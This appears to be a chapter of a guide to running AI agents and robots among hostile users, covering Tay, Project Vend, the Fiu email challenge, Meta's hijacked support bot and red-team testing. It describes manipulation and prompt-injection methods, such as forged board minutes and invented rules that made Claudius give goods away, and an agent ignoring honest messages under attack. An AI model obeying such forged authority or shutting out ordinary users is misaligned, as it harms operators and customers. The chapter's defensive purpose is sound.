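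## Running a software agent among hostile users

Hostile users can't physically damage a software agent, but they can cause other kinds of harm because the agent has to act on what they write. A shop's support agent, for example, takes orders, changes bookings and pays refunds for people it cannot see, some of whom want free goods, an embarrassing screenshot or just a reaction.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a cheerful teenage girl, on Twitter, where it was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within 16 hours it was posting racist and sexist abuse. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that Microsoft suspended the account after more than 96,000 tweets and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

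The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted whatever users tweeted after "repeat after me". This is a simpler explanation for its hateful posts than the common account that it learned hatred from its users. Microsoft's Peter Lee admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", although the company had prepared for many other kinds of abuse.

The two explanations for Tay's behaviour call for different repairs. An engineer can remove a repeat command in minutes, but an agent that learns from its most active users needs someone to check what it learns. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised, but did not publicly make either repair.

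Microsoft could hardly have checked each tweet by hand. Tay posted about 6,000 an hour, and a moderator reading one every five seconds would get through 720, so Microsoft would have needed nine moderators at any moment. An automatic check that blocked any tweet copying a user's words would have cost far less and stopped this particular trick.

### Taco Bell's drive-through

By August 2025, Taco Bell was using software to take spoken orders at more than 500 drive-throughs. Pranksters with camera phones tested it, and it accepted an order for 18,000 cups of water, according to Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025). Ha (2025) reports in *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI* that the customer wanted to get past the software and talk to a person, so the order was partly a complaint. A customer who could have asked for a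 staff member would have had less reason to order the water.

Taco Bell first changed staffing, advising restaurants to monitor the system and to pair it with employees at busy times. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025), a teaching summary, concluded that only people could do the job for now. Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* reports that the company has since expanded the system to more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, and that its data show orders take the same time as with staff or less.

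Employees still do some of the work. In a 2025 test, mystery shoppers made 120 visits to three chains that use voice AI to take orders. Staff stepped in on 30% of orders at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*. The article is favorable to the company that supplies Bojangles, and the percentages are consistent with about 40 visits per chain, so Taco Bell's true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The shoppers weren't pranksters, so these rates mostly reflect noise, accents and complicated orders.

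It is unclear whether Taco Bell has added an order cap, the obvious fix. A restaurant could set the cap at the size that only 0.1% of its past orders exceeded, and pass anything bigger to an employee. At 300 orders a day, staff would handle one honest large order about every three days.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with its own employees as hostile customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, worked with Anthropic on the project. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat service Slack.

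Employees tried to make Claudius misbehave from the start. According to Anthropic, it refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it gave in to haggling. It handed out discount codes, gave away goods including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius said it would drop the codes, then offered them again within days.

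Harmful requests are easier to refuse than requests for discounts because they cross a clear line. Discounts are a matter of degree, and each small concession looks reasonable next to the last one. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and could take payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to approve financial decisions.

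Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and most loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the compulsory checks and little to Seymour, the chief executive agent. Seymour approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade the other. An operator that wants a second opinion should get it from a person or from fixed rules.

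Some of the improvement came about because the customers, Anthropic's employees, had begun to tire of pressing for deals, much as passersby may tire of a new delivery robot. Some moved on to other tricks. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new chief executive. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had won the job of chief executive.

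Anthropic gave the agent to The Wall Street Journal in mid-November 2025 to find new attackers. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, describes what happened in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version of Claudius kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could message it, but then the paper gave nearly 70 journalists access. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all. Another journalist cited an invented compliance rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

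The second version, with Seymour in charge, arrived after a week and at first refused to lower prices. Long returned with a forged company document and fake board minutes suspending Seymour's powers. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversations had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so that it lost track of its instructions. Anthropic said this model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

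The loss was about $14 per journalist, which is small only because the shop was small. Claudius controlled every price, so one successful lie could empty the machine. If the payment system had required a person's approval for any sale below cost, the invented compliance rule and the fake board would have failed even if they had fooled the model.

A later test suggests that forged paperwork has become less effective. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. It also refused to buy firearms and marijuana. But the staff sent dozens of requests at once, and Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases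 it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

The letter was less elaborate than Long's forgeries and far fewer people were attacking, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco open to the public. Its agent, Luna, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The attendants make it a better model for a public launch than an unattended machine.

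### An email agent that anyone could attack

In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address, posted the address on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and challenged readers to make the agent reveal the contents of a secret file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of security instructions. It received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and another posed as an administrator of the software.

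Nobody got the secret, even after the totals reached 2,000 people and 6,000 attempts (Willison, 2026). If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.05%. But most of the attempts were single emails. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 at once, and Long's 140 messages support that.

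The systems around the model failed instead. Google's fraud detection suspended the email account, and Irarrázaval needed three days to get it back. Reading the first 4,000 emails cost $200, or 5 cents each, and the attackers could send them for free. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails that looked like prompt injection, and he had to restart it several times. When someone congratulated it on reaching the top of the forum, it replied that this could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information.

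This hardly mattered in a challenge, but a company's agent that behaved the same way would ignore honest customers whenever it was under attack. The operator might still count the week as a success because nothing leaked, so the operator should also count how many ordinary messages the agent answered properly.

### Flooding

In July 2025, 50 people went to a long dead-end street in San Francisco and ordered a Waymo at the same time. Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, organised the stunt and called it the first "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attacks that overwhelm websites with traffic. Nobody took a ride. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist (2025). Bedigan (2025) reports that the stunt shut down the service in the immediate area, and Hong (2026) reports that the closure lasted until the next morning.

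The fees came to $250, and $5 was little for each participant to pay for an evening out. Waymo's cars averaged about 19 rides a day in early 2026, so if the stunt tied up 50 of them for an hour, the company lost roughly 40 rides and recovered about $6 for each. This estimate leaves out the effect on riders who couldn't get a car that night.

Hong notes that California requires self-driving car companies to follow federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity. That guidance would have been little help here, because Walz's group hacked nothing and used the app as any customer does. A limit on cars per street would have worked better. If Waymo had sent no more than five cars at a time to a dead end and offered other riders a pick-up point around the corner, the 50 orders would have produced a short queue. The limit also treats all riders alike and needs no information about who they are.

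Some people flood an agent with requests because they want to use its computing power. According to Gizmodo, developers in 2026 reported that the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle could write computer code, and one built software to use it as a free AI service. Chipotle's spokeswoman told CIO that the viral example was Photoshopped and that the bot can't code. A restaurant's support agent doesn't need to write a thousand lines of code, so a low limit on the length of its replies would make it nearly worthless to such developers.

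### Limits, and whom they shut out

The usual defence against floods is a rate limit. One common kind gives each user a stock of tokens and takes one for every message:

tokens = min(B, tokens + r·t)

Here B is the most tokens a user can hold, r is the number of tokens the user regains per minute, and t is the time in minutes since the last message. With B = 10 and r = 1, a customer can send ten quick messages and then one a minute, a limit few people would notice. A script that sends thousands gets ten replies at once and then one a minute. That could still add up to about 1,450 replies a day, costing the operator $72 at Irarrázaval's 5 cents a message, so it is sensible to add a daily maximum of 100 messages.

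Per-user limits fail when an attack comes from many users. Fiu's attackers sent an average of 2.5 emails each, so a limit of ten emails per person would have stopped hardly any of them. The operator also needs a limit on total use of the service, with some capacity reserved for people who already have an order or a booking. The drawback is that newcomers with urgent questions wait longest.

Identity checks are the hardest of these measures to get right because they must stop thieves without locking out owners. Meta launched an AI support assistant in March 2026 to help people with their accounts. Attackers asked it to link other people's Instagram accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot* (Roth, 2026) reports that 20,225 accounts were likely hijacked, based on a notice Meta filed with the state of Maine.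 Some owners then couldn't use the assistant to recover their accounts and had no way to reach a person, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026).

| Measure | What it stops | Whom it can shut out unfairly | A remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Scripts and repeated attempts from one account | People who share an internet address, as in a library or a hostel | Count by account where there is one |
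| Deposit or no-show fee | Sham orders | People without a bank card, or with little money in the account | Ask only for large or unusual orders |
| Order cap | Absurd quantities | Schools, charities and big families | Pass large orders to staff |
| Identity check | Account theft, banned users returning | People without a phone or matching documents, or in hiding from someone | Ask only before changes that are hard to undo |
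| Hand-over to a person | Errors that the software can't resolve | Deaf customers if it is a phone line, and speakers of other languages | Offer text and translation |

An attacker can also flood the hand-over to staff. Suppose an agent has 1,000 conversations a day and passes 5% of them to staff, who spend six minutes on each, or five hours in total. A script that opens 200 more conversations and asks for a person every time adds over three hours, even if staff need only a minute to recognise each fake. The rate limit therefore has to apply before the hand-over, but customers shouldn't need to pass a quiz to reach a human. If Ha is right, the man who asked for 18,000 cups of water was trying to reach one.

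### Replying to insults

Many hostile messages insult the agent without requesting anything. Researchers have tested several kinds of reply, mostly on voice assistants and older chatbots. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowd workers to rate existing systems' replies to abuse. Polite refusals consistently scored well, while ratings of some other replies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse.

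In an experiment by Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020), 98 people insulted, threatened or swore at three voice agents. One agent avoided the subject, one replied with empathy and one retaliated verbally. Participants felt less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic agent than after talking to either of the others. But the experiment required them to be abusive, and guilt felt in a laboratory may not change how people behave at home.

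Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) instead measured the behaviour of real users who were offensive to a conversational agent unprompted. Empathetic replies again worked better than avoidance or retaliation. Changing the topic almost always helped, as did using the user's name if they had given it. After the avoidance reply typical of commercial assistants, 92% of offenders were offensive again. The best combination of strategies cut this to 43%.

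These results seem to conflict with the evidence on robots, where pleas for sympathy mostly failed. The difference may be that a pleading robot asks the attacker to pity it, while an empathetic assistant can acknowledge that the user is upset. Voice assistant users are also often alone, without friends to impress.

A support agent can change the subject more easily than a general chatbot, because it can return to the problem the customer usually came with. A reply such as "I'm sorry this has been frustrating. What's your order number? I'll check the refund" avoids reproach and gives an angry customer something to do. The agent should respond this way to swearing about a lost parcel for as long as the customer keeps answering. But if a customer makes threats or sexually harasses the agent, the operator can reasonably end the conversation after one clear warning.

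Passing an abusive user to a human employee exposes the employee to abuse that can hurt them. Staff can instead take over the case without joining the live conversation and reply later by email. Strait and colleagues suggest that software could recognise abuse more reliably by keeping a model of each person it talks to. That would help with habitual abusers, but it means storing a judgement about every customer's temper. An operator can get most of the benefit by counting each user's warnings and deleting the count after a few months.

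### Ending the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its chat app. The feature is meant for extreme cases, such as repeated requests for sexual content involving children or for help with mass violence. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic told the models not to end a chat when someone might be about to harm themselves or others.

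Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly as a simple precaution in case the model's welfare matters, though the company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users pursued them. It also tended to end such conversations in simulations that allowed it to. Anthropic called the feature an experiment that it would keep refining. By January 2026, its published constitution for Claude listed the ability in both the chat app and Claude Code, its programming tool.

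The tests may not show suffering, because a model trained on human writing could produce signs of distress whether or not it feels anything. This doubt matters less for the feature, since little is lost if the model feels nothing. The larger risk is cutting off a person who needs help. Anthropic makes an exception for people in danger, but it works only if the model recognises them.

Anthropic blocks new messages in a closed conversation, but the user can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This makes a mistaken ending easy to repair, but it also makes the feature a poor defence against a determined abuser, so operators shouldn't expect it to reduce their abuse figures much. An ending can also provoke more abuse, as it did with the church robot that Blair and colleagues observed.

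A bank or airline that let its agent end abusive conversations would face a harder choice, because its customers can't get help with a lost bag or a locked account from another company's chatbot. Suppose an agent has 100,000 conversations a month and 1% are persistently abusive. If its software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it closes 950 conversations correctly and 495 by mistake, so about a third of the people it cuts off have done nothing wrong. Every closing message, including those sent to abusers, should therefore give a case number and another way to get help.

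### Which lessons carry over from robots

Robot operators can reuse much of their planning for software agents, but a single trick can be used more widely against software. The man in Denver who egged Waymos had to trap each car himself, but the method for taking over Instagram accounts spread through Telegram channels, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Anyone who saw the method could use it, because every customer was talking to the same chatbot.

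One defence is a circuit breaker, which pauses an action across the whole service when it becomes unusually common. If an assistant normally links 300 new email addresses a day, the operator could stop it at 900 and send further requests to staff. This limits a sudden attack but can miss a slow one. Meta launched its assistant in March and patched it at the end of May. If the takeovers were spread evenly over that period, there would have been about 220 to 330 a day, too few to trip the breaker, so somebody also has to check a random sample of completed changes. A prankster could also trip the breaker on purpose and leave honest users waiting, so it should pause only the affected action and not the whole agent.

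The table sorts the lessons by how well they transfer.

| Lesson or condition | For a software agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a few repeat attackers | Carries over | Long beat both versions of the newsroom agent. One sender tried 20 variations on Fiu in four minutes. |
| Limit the loss per incident | Carries over | One invented rule made everything in the newsroom machine free. In a case that Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, takes from a social media post, a customer spent an hour talking a British shop's chatbot up to an 80% discount on an order worth thousands of pounds, and the shop cancelled the order. A fixed maximum discount would have prevented the dispute. |
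| Recover fast | Carries over | Fiu lost its email account for three days although no attack on its secret succeeded. Waymo's riders lost service in one area overnight. |
| Ask who is aggrieved | Carries over | The customer who ordered 18,000 cups of water wanted a person. Instagram users who had lost their accounts wanted one too. |
| An attacker reaches one machine at a time | Changes: one trick works on every copy | "Repeat after me" worked for anyone who tweeted at Tay, and strangers shared the Instagram method. |
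| Attackers are nearby and on camera | Changes: they are remote and often anonymous | Fiu had 1,600 senders, one under a false title. Anthropic's employees used Slack, where colleagues knew them, so Project Vend probably understates how boldly strangers would behave. |
| Repair means a crew and spare parts | Changes: a reset or a patch | Irarrázaval restarted Fiu in place. Meta patched its assistant over a weekend, but more users reported losing accounts the following Tuesday, and a patch doesn't return a stolen account. |
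| Leave before a crowd gathers | Does not carry over | An agent has no street to leave. Its nearest equivalent is a limit on total traffic, since Fiu's 1,600 senders never had to meet. |
| Stay near parents | Does not carry over | A chat agent can't see who is in the room, and may not know that the user is a child. |
| Ask onlookers for help | Does not carry over to private chats | In Anthropic's shared Slack channel, one colleague stopped Claudius from signing an illegal contract for onions and another from hiring a guard below the minimum wage. A customer alone with a support agent has no such witness. |

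## Testing whether the machine withstands attack

It is safer to test a robot's defences in stages than to discover their weaknesses on a busy street. Testing starts in a workshop, then moves to a closed yard, where people are paid to attack the robot. The robot then meets the public, first with a minder beside it and later alone. If it fails at one stage, it goes back to the one before.

| Stage | What the team measures | Who may stop the test |
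|---|---|---|
| Bench tests | Damage after blows, time to notice a covered lens, behaviour when the radio link drops | The engineer running the test |
| Staged attacks | Time until the robot calls for help, tasks completed, false alarms | Any tester, the remote operator or the safety officer |
| Attended pilot | Incidents, near misses, complaints, rescues by staff | The minder, the remote operator or the city's contact |
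| Unattended pilot | Incident rate, completion despite incidents, availability, injuries, complaints | The remote operator or the city's contact, and any injury stops it automatically |

On the bench, engineers start with the hammer blows of an IK impact test, then add abuse that the IK code doesn't cover, such as dried beer in a latch. They need to repeat each test more times than seems necessary, because a robot that misses one covered lens in four would still detect ten in a row about 6% of the time.

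The operator pays adults to block, tip, blindfold and rob the robot in staged attacks. A safety officer holds a switch that cuts the motors, and should not report to the manager whose launch date depends on the result. Half of the encounters should be harmless, such as a wheelchair user waiting at a ramp or somebody tying a shoelace in the robot's path. Otherwise a robot that treated everyone as an attacker would get the best score. After the scripted attacks, the testers get an afternoon to do as they like, and earn a bonus for each new way they find to stop the robot.

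Remote operators should know that some of the month's calls will be staged, but not which ones. The safety officer also has to warn the police dispatcher, or a staged attack may bring a real patrol car.

Paid testers can't show how often attacks will happen, or how far a drunken crowd would go. They also know that somebody will step in, and knowing this made a few of Soni and Fox's volunteers bolder.

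### What the 2026 checklist adds

University researchers have long run attended pilots, but they rarely publish what went wrong. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) set out to record it in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*. The team had 42 years of combined experience with public robots in North America and Europe, and each member listed the steps they had taken or wished they had taken. They merged the lists into 48 topics, sorted by phase (before, during and after) and domain (robot, human and public). Six outside experts then each spent an hour reviewing the draft and mostly suggested additions.

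Some of the items would also suit a delivery company, such as visiting the site at the hour when the robot will work there and giving the public a way to reach someone and have their data removed. One of the researchers, Sydney Thompson, used the topics to plan a deployment in a university rotunda, and wrote a guide for handlers on what to do when things go wrong. More people came than expected, so the robot moved more than planned and a motor overheated. The same robot had worked at other sites, but nobody had tested it among so many people. An operator should therefore test at the busiest hour its robots will face, even where it expects no attacks.

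Liang and colleagues mention hostile people only in passing. Their topic on robot support covers who is physically present and what they do when errors occur, and their topic on risk management recommends staying in close contact with guards and janitors. In discussing researchers' welfare, they mention being prepared for violence by bystanders. Operators should take that risk seriously, because minders have to stand next to a robot that people want to kick. Minders need permission to walk away and leave the robot behind.

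The checklist is for running a study, so it gives no pass marks and doesn't help anyone decide whether a robot is tough enough to work alone. No expert in the global south has contributed to it yet.

### Consent, children and cameras

*Dangerous HRI* (2019) defines dangerous human-robot interaction as situations in which people, including bystanders, run some risk of bodily harm. A staged kick fits this definition because the tester can break a toe, and a passerby who thinks the attack is real may try to intervene. Staged attacks should therefore take place behind a fence, with testers who have agreed to the specific risks, wear safety shoes and can quit without losing their pay. Fire tests should take place in a battery laboratory.

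Nobody should pay or prompt a child to abuse a robot. Nishiwaki and colleagues had an assistant show children how to block a robot, which may be defensible in a laboratory study. An operator only needs to know what children do unprompted, which it can learn by watching. Staff should step in as soon as a child could get hurt, even though this spoils the observation.

Plans should also go through an ethics review before any pilot at the real site, as Liang and colleagues advise. Companies often lack the review boards that universities have, so a city could require an outside review as a permit condition.

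Recording the public also carries a legal risk. Two class-action lawsuits accuse Coco and Serve of collecting people's face and hand data through their robots' cameras in violation of Illinois's biometric privacy law, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. Both companies deny it. A test team that matched repeat attackers by their faces would risk the same accusation, so it should match them by clothing, place and time of day instead.

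### How many deliveries a test needs

The earlier calculation for 1,000 clean deliveries works for any number n, where r is the highest incident rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications, for samples of more than 30. Showing that a robot's incident rate is below 0.5% therefore takes 600 deliveries without an incident, which ten robots making 20 a day each would complete in three days. One incident raises the requirement to about 950 deliveries. Over a month the fleet would make 6,000 deliveries, and could have up to 20 incidents and still show a rate below 0.5%.

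The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 60 of the 600 deliveries were after 9 p.m., the limit for late deliveries is 3/60, or 5%, which is higher than the rate Kiwibot reported in Berkeley.

Comparing two versions of a robot takes many more deliveries. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number needed in each group:

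n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall in the incident rate from 2% to 1% requires n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 deliveries in each group. The ten robots would need just over three weeks to complete the deliveries for both groups.

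The operator should plan the trial around the smallest fall that would justify the minder's wage, rather than the fall seen in a small pilot. Naqvi and colleagues warn against taking the expected fall from a small pilot because small samples give unstable estimates. The earlier minder trial of 860 deliveries in each group, for instance, assumed a fall from 2% to 0.5%. If the true fall is only to 1%, a trial of that size has a 40% chance of detecting it.

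Measuring how often robots complete deliveries despite incidents takes even longer on the street, because only the affected deliveries count. At an incident rate of 0.5%, collecting 25 incidents takes about 5,000 deliveries. If 20 of those 25 orders still arrive, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 91%. Testers can stage 25 attacks in a day, though these may be milder or harsher than real ones.

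### Why these figures are too hopeful

Both calculations assume that incidents are independent, but crowds cause them in clusters. Suppose that one day in ten is a crowd night, on which people attack 20 of the fleet's 200 deliveries, and that nothing happens on other days. The average rate is then 1%, twice the 0.5% upper limit calculated from 600 clean deliveries. If incidents were independent, the chance of 600 clean deliveries at that rate would be 0.2%. With crowd nights it is 73%, because the fleet makes 600 deliveries in only three days, and three days often pass without a crowd night.

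Counting days as well as deliveries gives a better test. If thirty days pass without a bad one, bad days are unlikely to be as common as one in ten, however many deliveries were made each day.

For comparisons, statisticians multiply the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of deliveries in a cluster, such as one night. The intracluster correlation (ICC) is 0 if deliveries in the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same outcome. The table applies the design effect to the 2,300 deliveries.

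| Cluster | Deliveries per group if ICC = 0.01 | Deliveries per group if ICC = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's day (20 deliveries) | 2,800 | 4,500 |
| The whole fleet's day (200 deliveries) | 6,900 | 25,300 |

Most intraclass correlations (ICCs) in educational research, where the clusters are often classes, lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Nobody seems to have published an ICC for attacks on robots, so an operator has to estimate it from its own logs.

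Repeat attackers are harder to correct for. In the trial with 2,300 deliveries in each group, the operator would expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other. A single person as persistent as the man behind some 30 egg attacks in Denver could create or erase that difference, depending on which version of the robot he met. The operator should analyse the results with and without the most frequent attacker, and distrust any conclusion that differs between the two analyses.

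### Time slots and matched districts

If an operator tests one version of the robot in spring and another in summer, changes in the weather and school holidays could also affect the results. The operator can avoid this by switching a defence on and off in the same streets, in randomly chosen time slots, as the Osaka team did with its escape planner. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment.

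Switchback tests, which turn a feature on and off in different time slots, can be distorted by carryover from one slot to the next. If an alarm frightens off some teenagers on Monday, they may also stay away on Tuesday, when it is off, and the alarm will seem less effective than it is. Longer slots give such effects time to fade but leave fewer slots to compare, a trade-off that *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats as central to the design. For operators that don't know how long the effect lasts, *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of switchbacks to find out.

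*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) emphasises that many deliveries can't make up for few time slots. In a four-day trial with the alarm on for two days, there are only six ways to choose those two days. Even if the alarm does nothing, the two quietest days will be the alarm days one time in six, so no result can reach the usual 5% significance level, however many deliveries the robots make. In an eight-day trial with the alarm on for four days, there are 70 ways, and the chance that the alarm days are the four quietest falls to 1.4%. If the alarm's effect carries over into the next day, the operator can use two-day slots and discard the first day of each, so eight usable days take 16 days.

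Some measures, such as consulting residents or putting up posters, can't be switched off the next morning. For these, the operator can pair districts with similar past incidents, bars and schools, and toss a coin to decide which district in each pair gets the measure. *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) calls randomising without pairs self-destructive where pairing is feasible. At least five pairs are needed, because the chance that the treated district does better in all five by luck is 1 in 32, or 3%. A small city may not have ten comparable districts, and the same skaters may visit several of them.

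Both designs fail if the robot changes halfway. During Chicago's pilot, Serve began making its robots behave differently near bus shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. Delaying a safety fix for the sake of an experiment would be wrong, but deliveries before and after the fix test different versions of the robot. The log should record the software version for every trip, and the team should restart any count that the change could affect.

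### Testing software agents with outsiders

A software agent can be tested on a copy with dummy money and invented customers, much as a robot is tested in a closed yard. Outsiders should try to make it pay false refunds, reveal private data or stop answering, because the agent's developers tend to test the attacks they have already thought of. Some testers should send many quick messages, and others should work on the agent patiently for hours, as the journalist with the Soviet vending machine did. The test should also include ordinary requests, because otherwise an agent that ignores everyone would score perfectly.

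If testers fail to produce a forbidden action in 1,000 sessions, the 3/n rule puts the success rate for similar attackers below 0.3%, with about 95% confidence. But real attackers copy whatever works, so one success can make later attacks much easier. For damaging actions, a single success should count as a failed test, and the fix should include a limit outside the model as well as better instructions.

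Test results also go out of date. The supplier may update the model, or the operator may edit its instructions or give it a new tool, and any of these changes can reopen an old vulnerability. The operator should keep a record of every attack that has worked and rerun them all after each change. This won't catch new kinds of attack, and people found ways past every model in the 2025 contest. If an agent has 5,000 conversations a day and 1% of them are attacks, it faces as many attacks in 20 days as it did in those 1,000 test sessions. Bringing in new outside testers every three months, even if nothing has changed, would be a reasonable minimum.

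### Counting harm and complaints

A robot can have high uptime and still hurt people. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* relays a report that a robot's safety flag struck someone in Chicago, and complaints that robots had blocked emergency vehicles.

No pilot trial is long enough to show that serious injuries are rare. To rule out a rate of one serious injury per 100,000 deliveries, ten robots would have to make 300,000 deliveries without one, which would take about four years. The team therefore has to count near misses too, such as people jumping aside or stepping into the road. MassRobotics recommends incident reporting modelled on aviation safety, which would let companies learn from each other's failures.

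Complaint counts depend heavily on how easy it is to complain. Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, gets few complaints, its programme manager says in Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* Chicago's fleet is of similar size, but complaints there became common enough for the city to add a delivery robot category to its 311 line, according to Popular Science. A petition against the robots, which had more than 4,600 signatures by October 2026, also has a field for describing incidents, CBS News reports. An operator that counts only calls to its own number will miss complaints made to the city or to the operator's opponents.

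### An acceptance table

The city and the operator should agree on the pass marks before the first pilot. The ones below are examples for a fleet of ten delivery robots and a support agent. Someone other than the fleet manager should check the logs.

| Measure | How obtained | Illustrative pass mark | What failure looks like in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries to people | Impact sensors, staff reports, reports to the city | None that needs treatment | A hard knock on a trip marked as completed, with no report |
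| Near misses | Random sample of 100 trips on camera | At most 5 trips on which someone has to jump aside or leave the sidewalk | Repeated sudden stops at the same corner |
| Complaints | Robot's phone line, 311 and opponents' published reports | At most 2 per 1,000 deliveries | A complaint about a time and place where the trip looks normal |
| Incident rate | Unattended pilot | At most 20 in 6,000 deliveries over 30 days, including a crowd night | Unexplained stops that share a street, an hour or a person |
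| Completion despite incidents | Staged attacks, then the pilots | 40 of 50 staged attacks | Orders cancelled minutes after a stop and blamed on the customer |
| Availability | Unattended pilot | 95% of planned hours | A long gap between the last movement and the first human response |
| Noticing a covered lens | Bench tests | 60 of 60 | Camera status normal while the picture is plain grey |
| False alarms | Harmless testers in the staged attacks | At most 2 in 100 encounters | Calls that remote operators close within seconds |
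| Forbidden actions by the software agent | Outside testers | None in 1,000 sessions | A refund with no matching order or approval |
| Ordinary requests answered during an attack | Genuine-looking requests mixed into the test | 95% | Messages opened but never answered |
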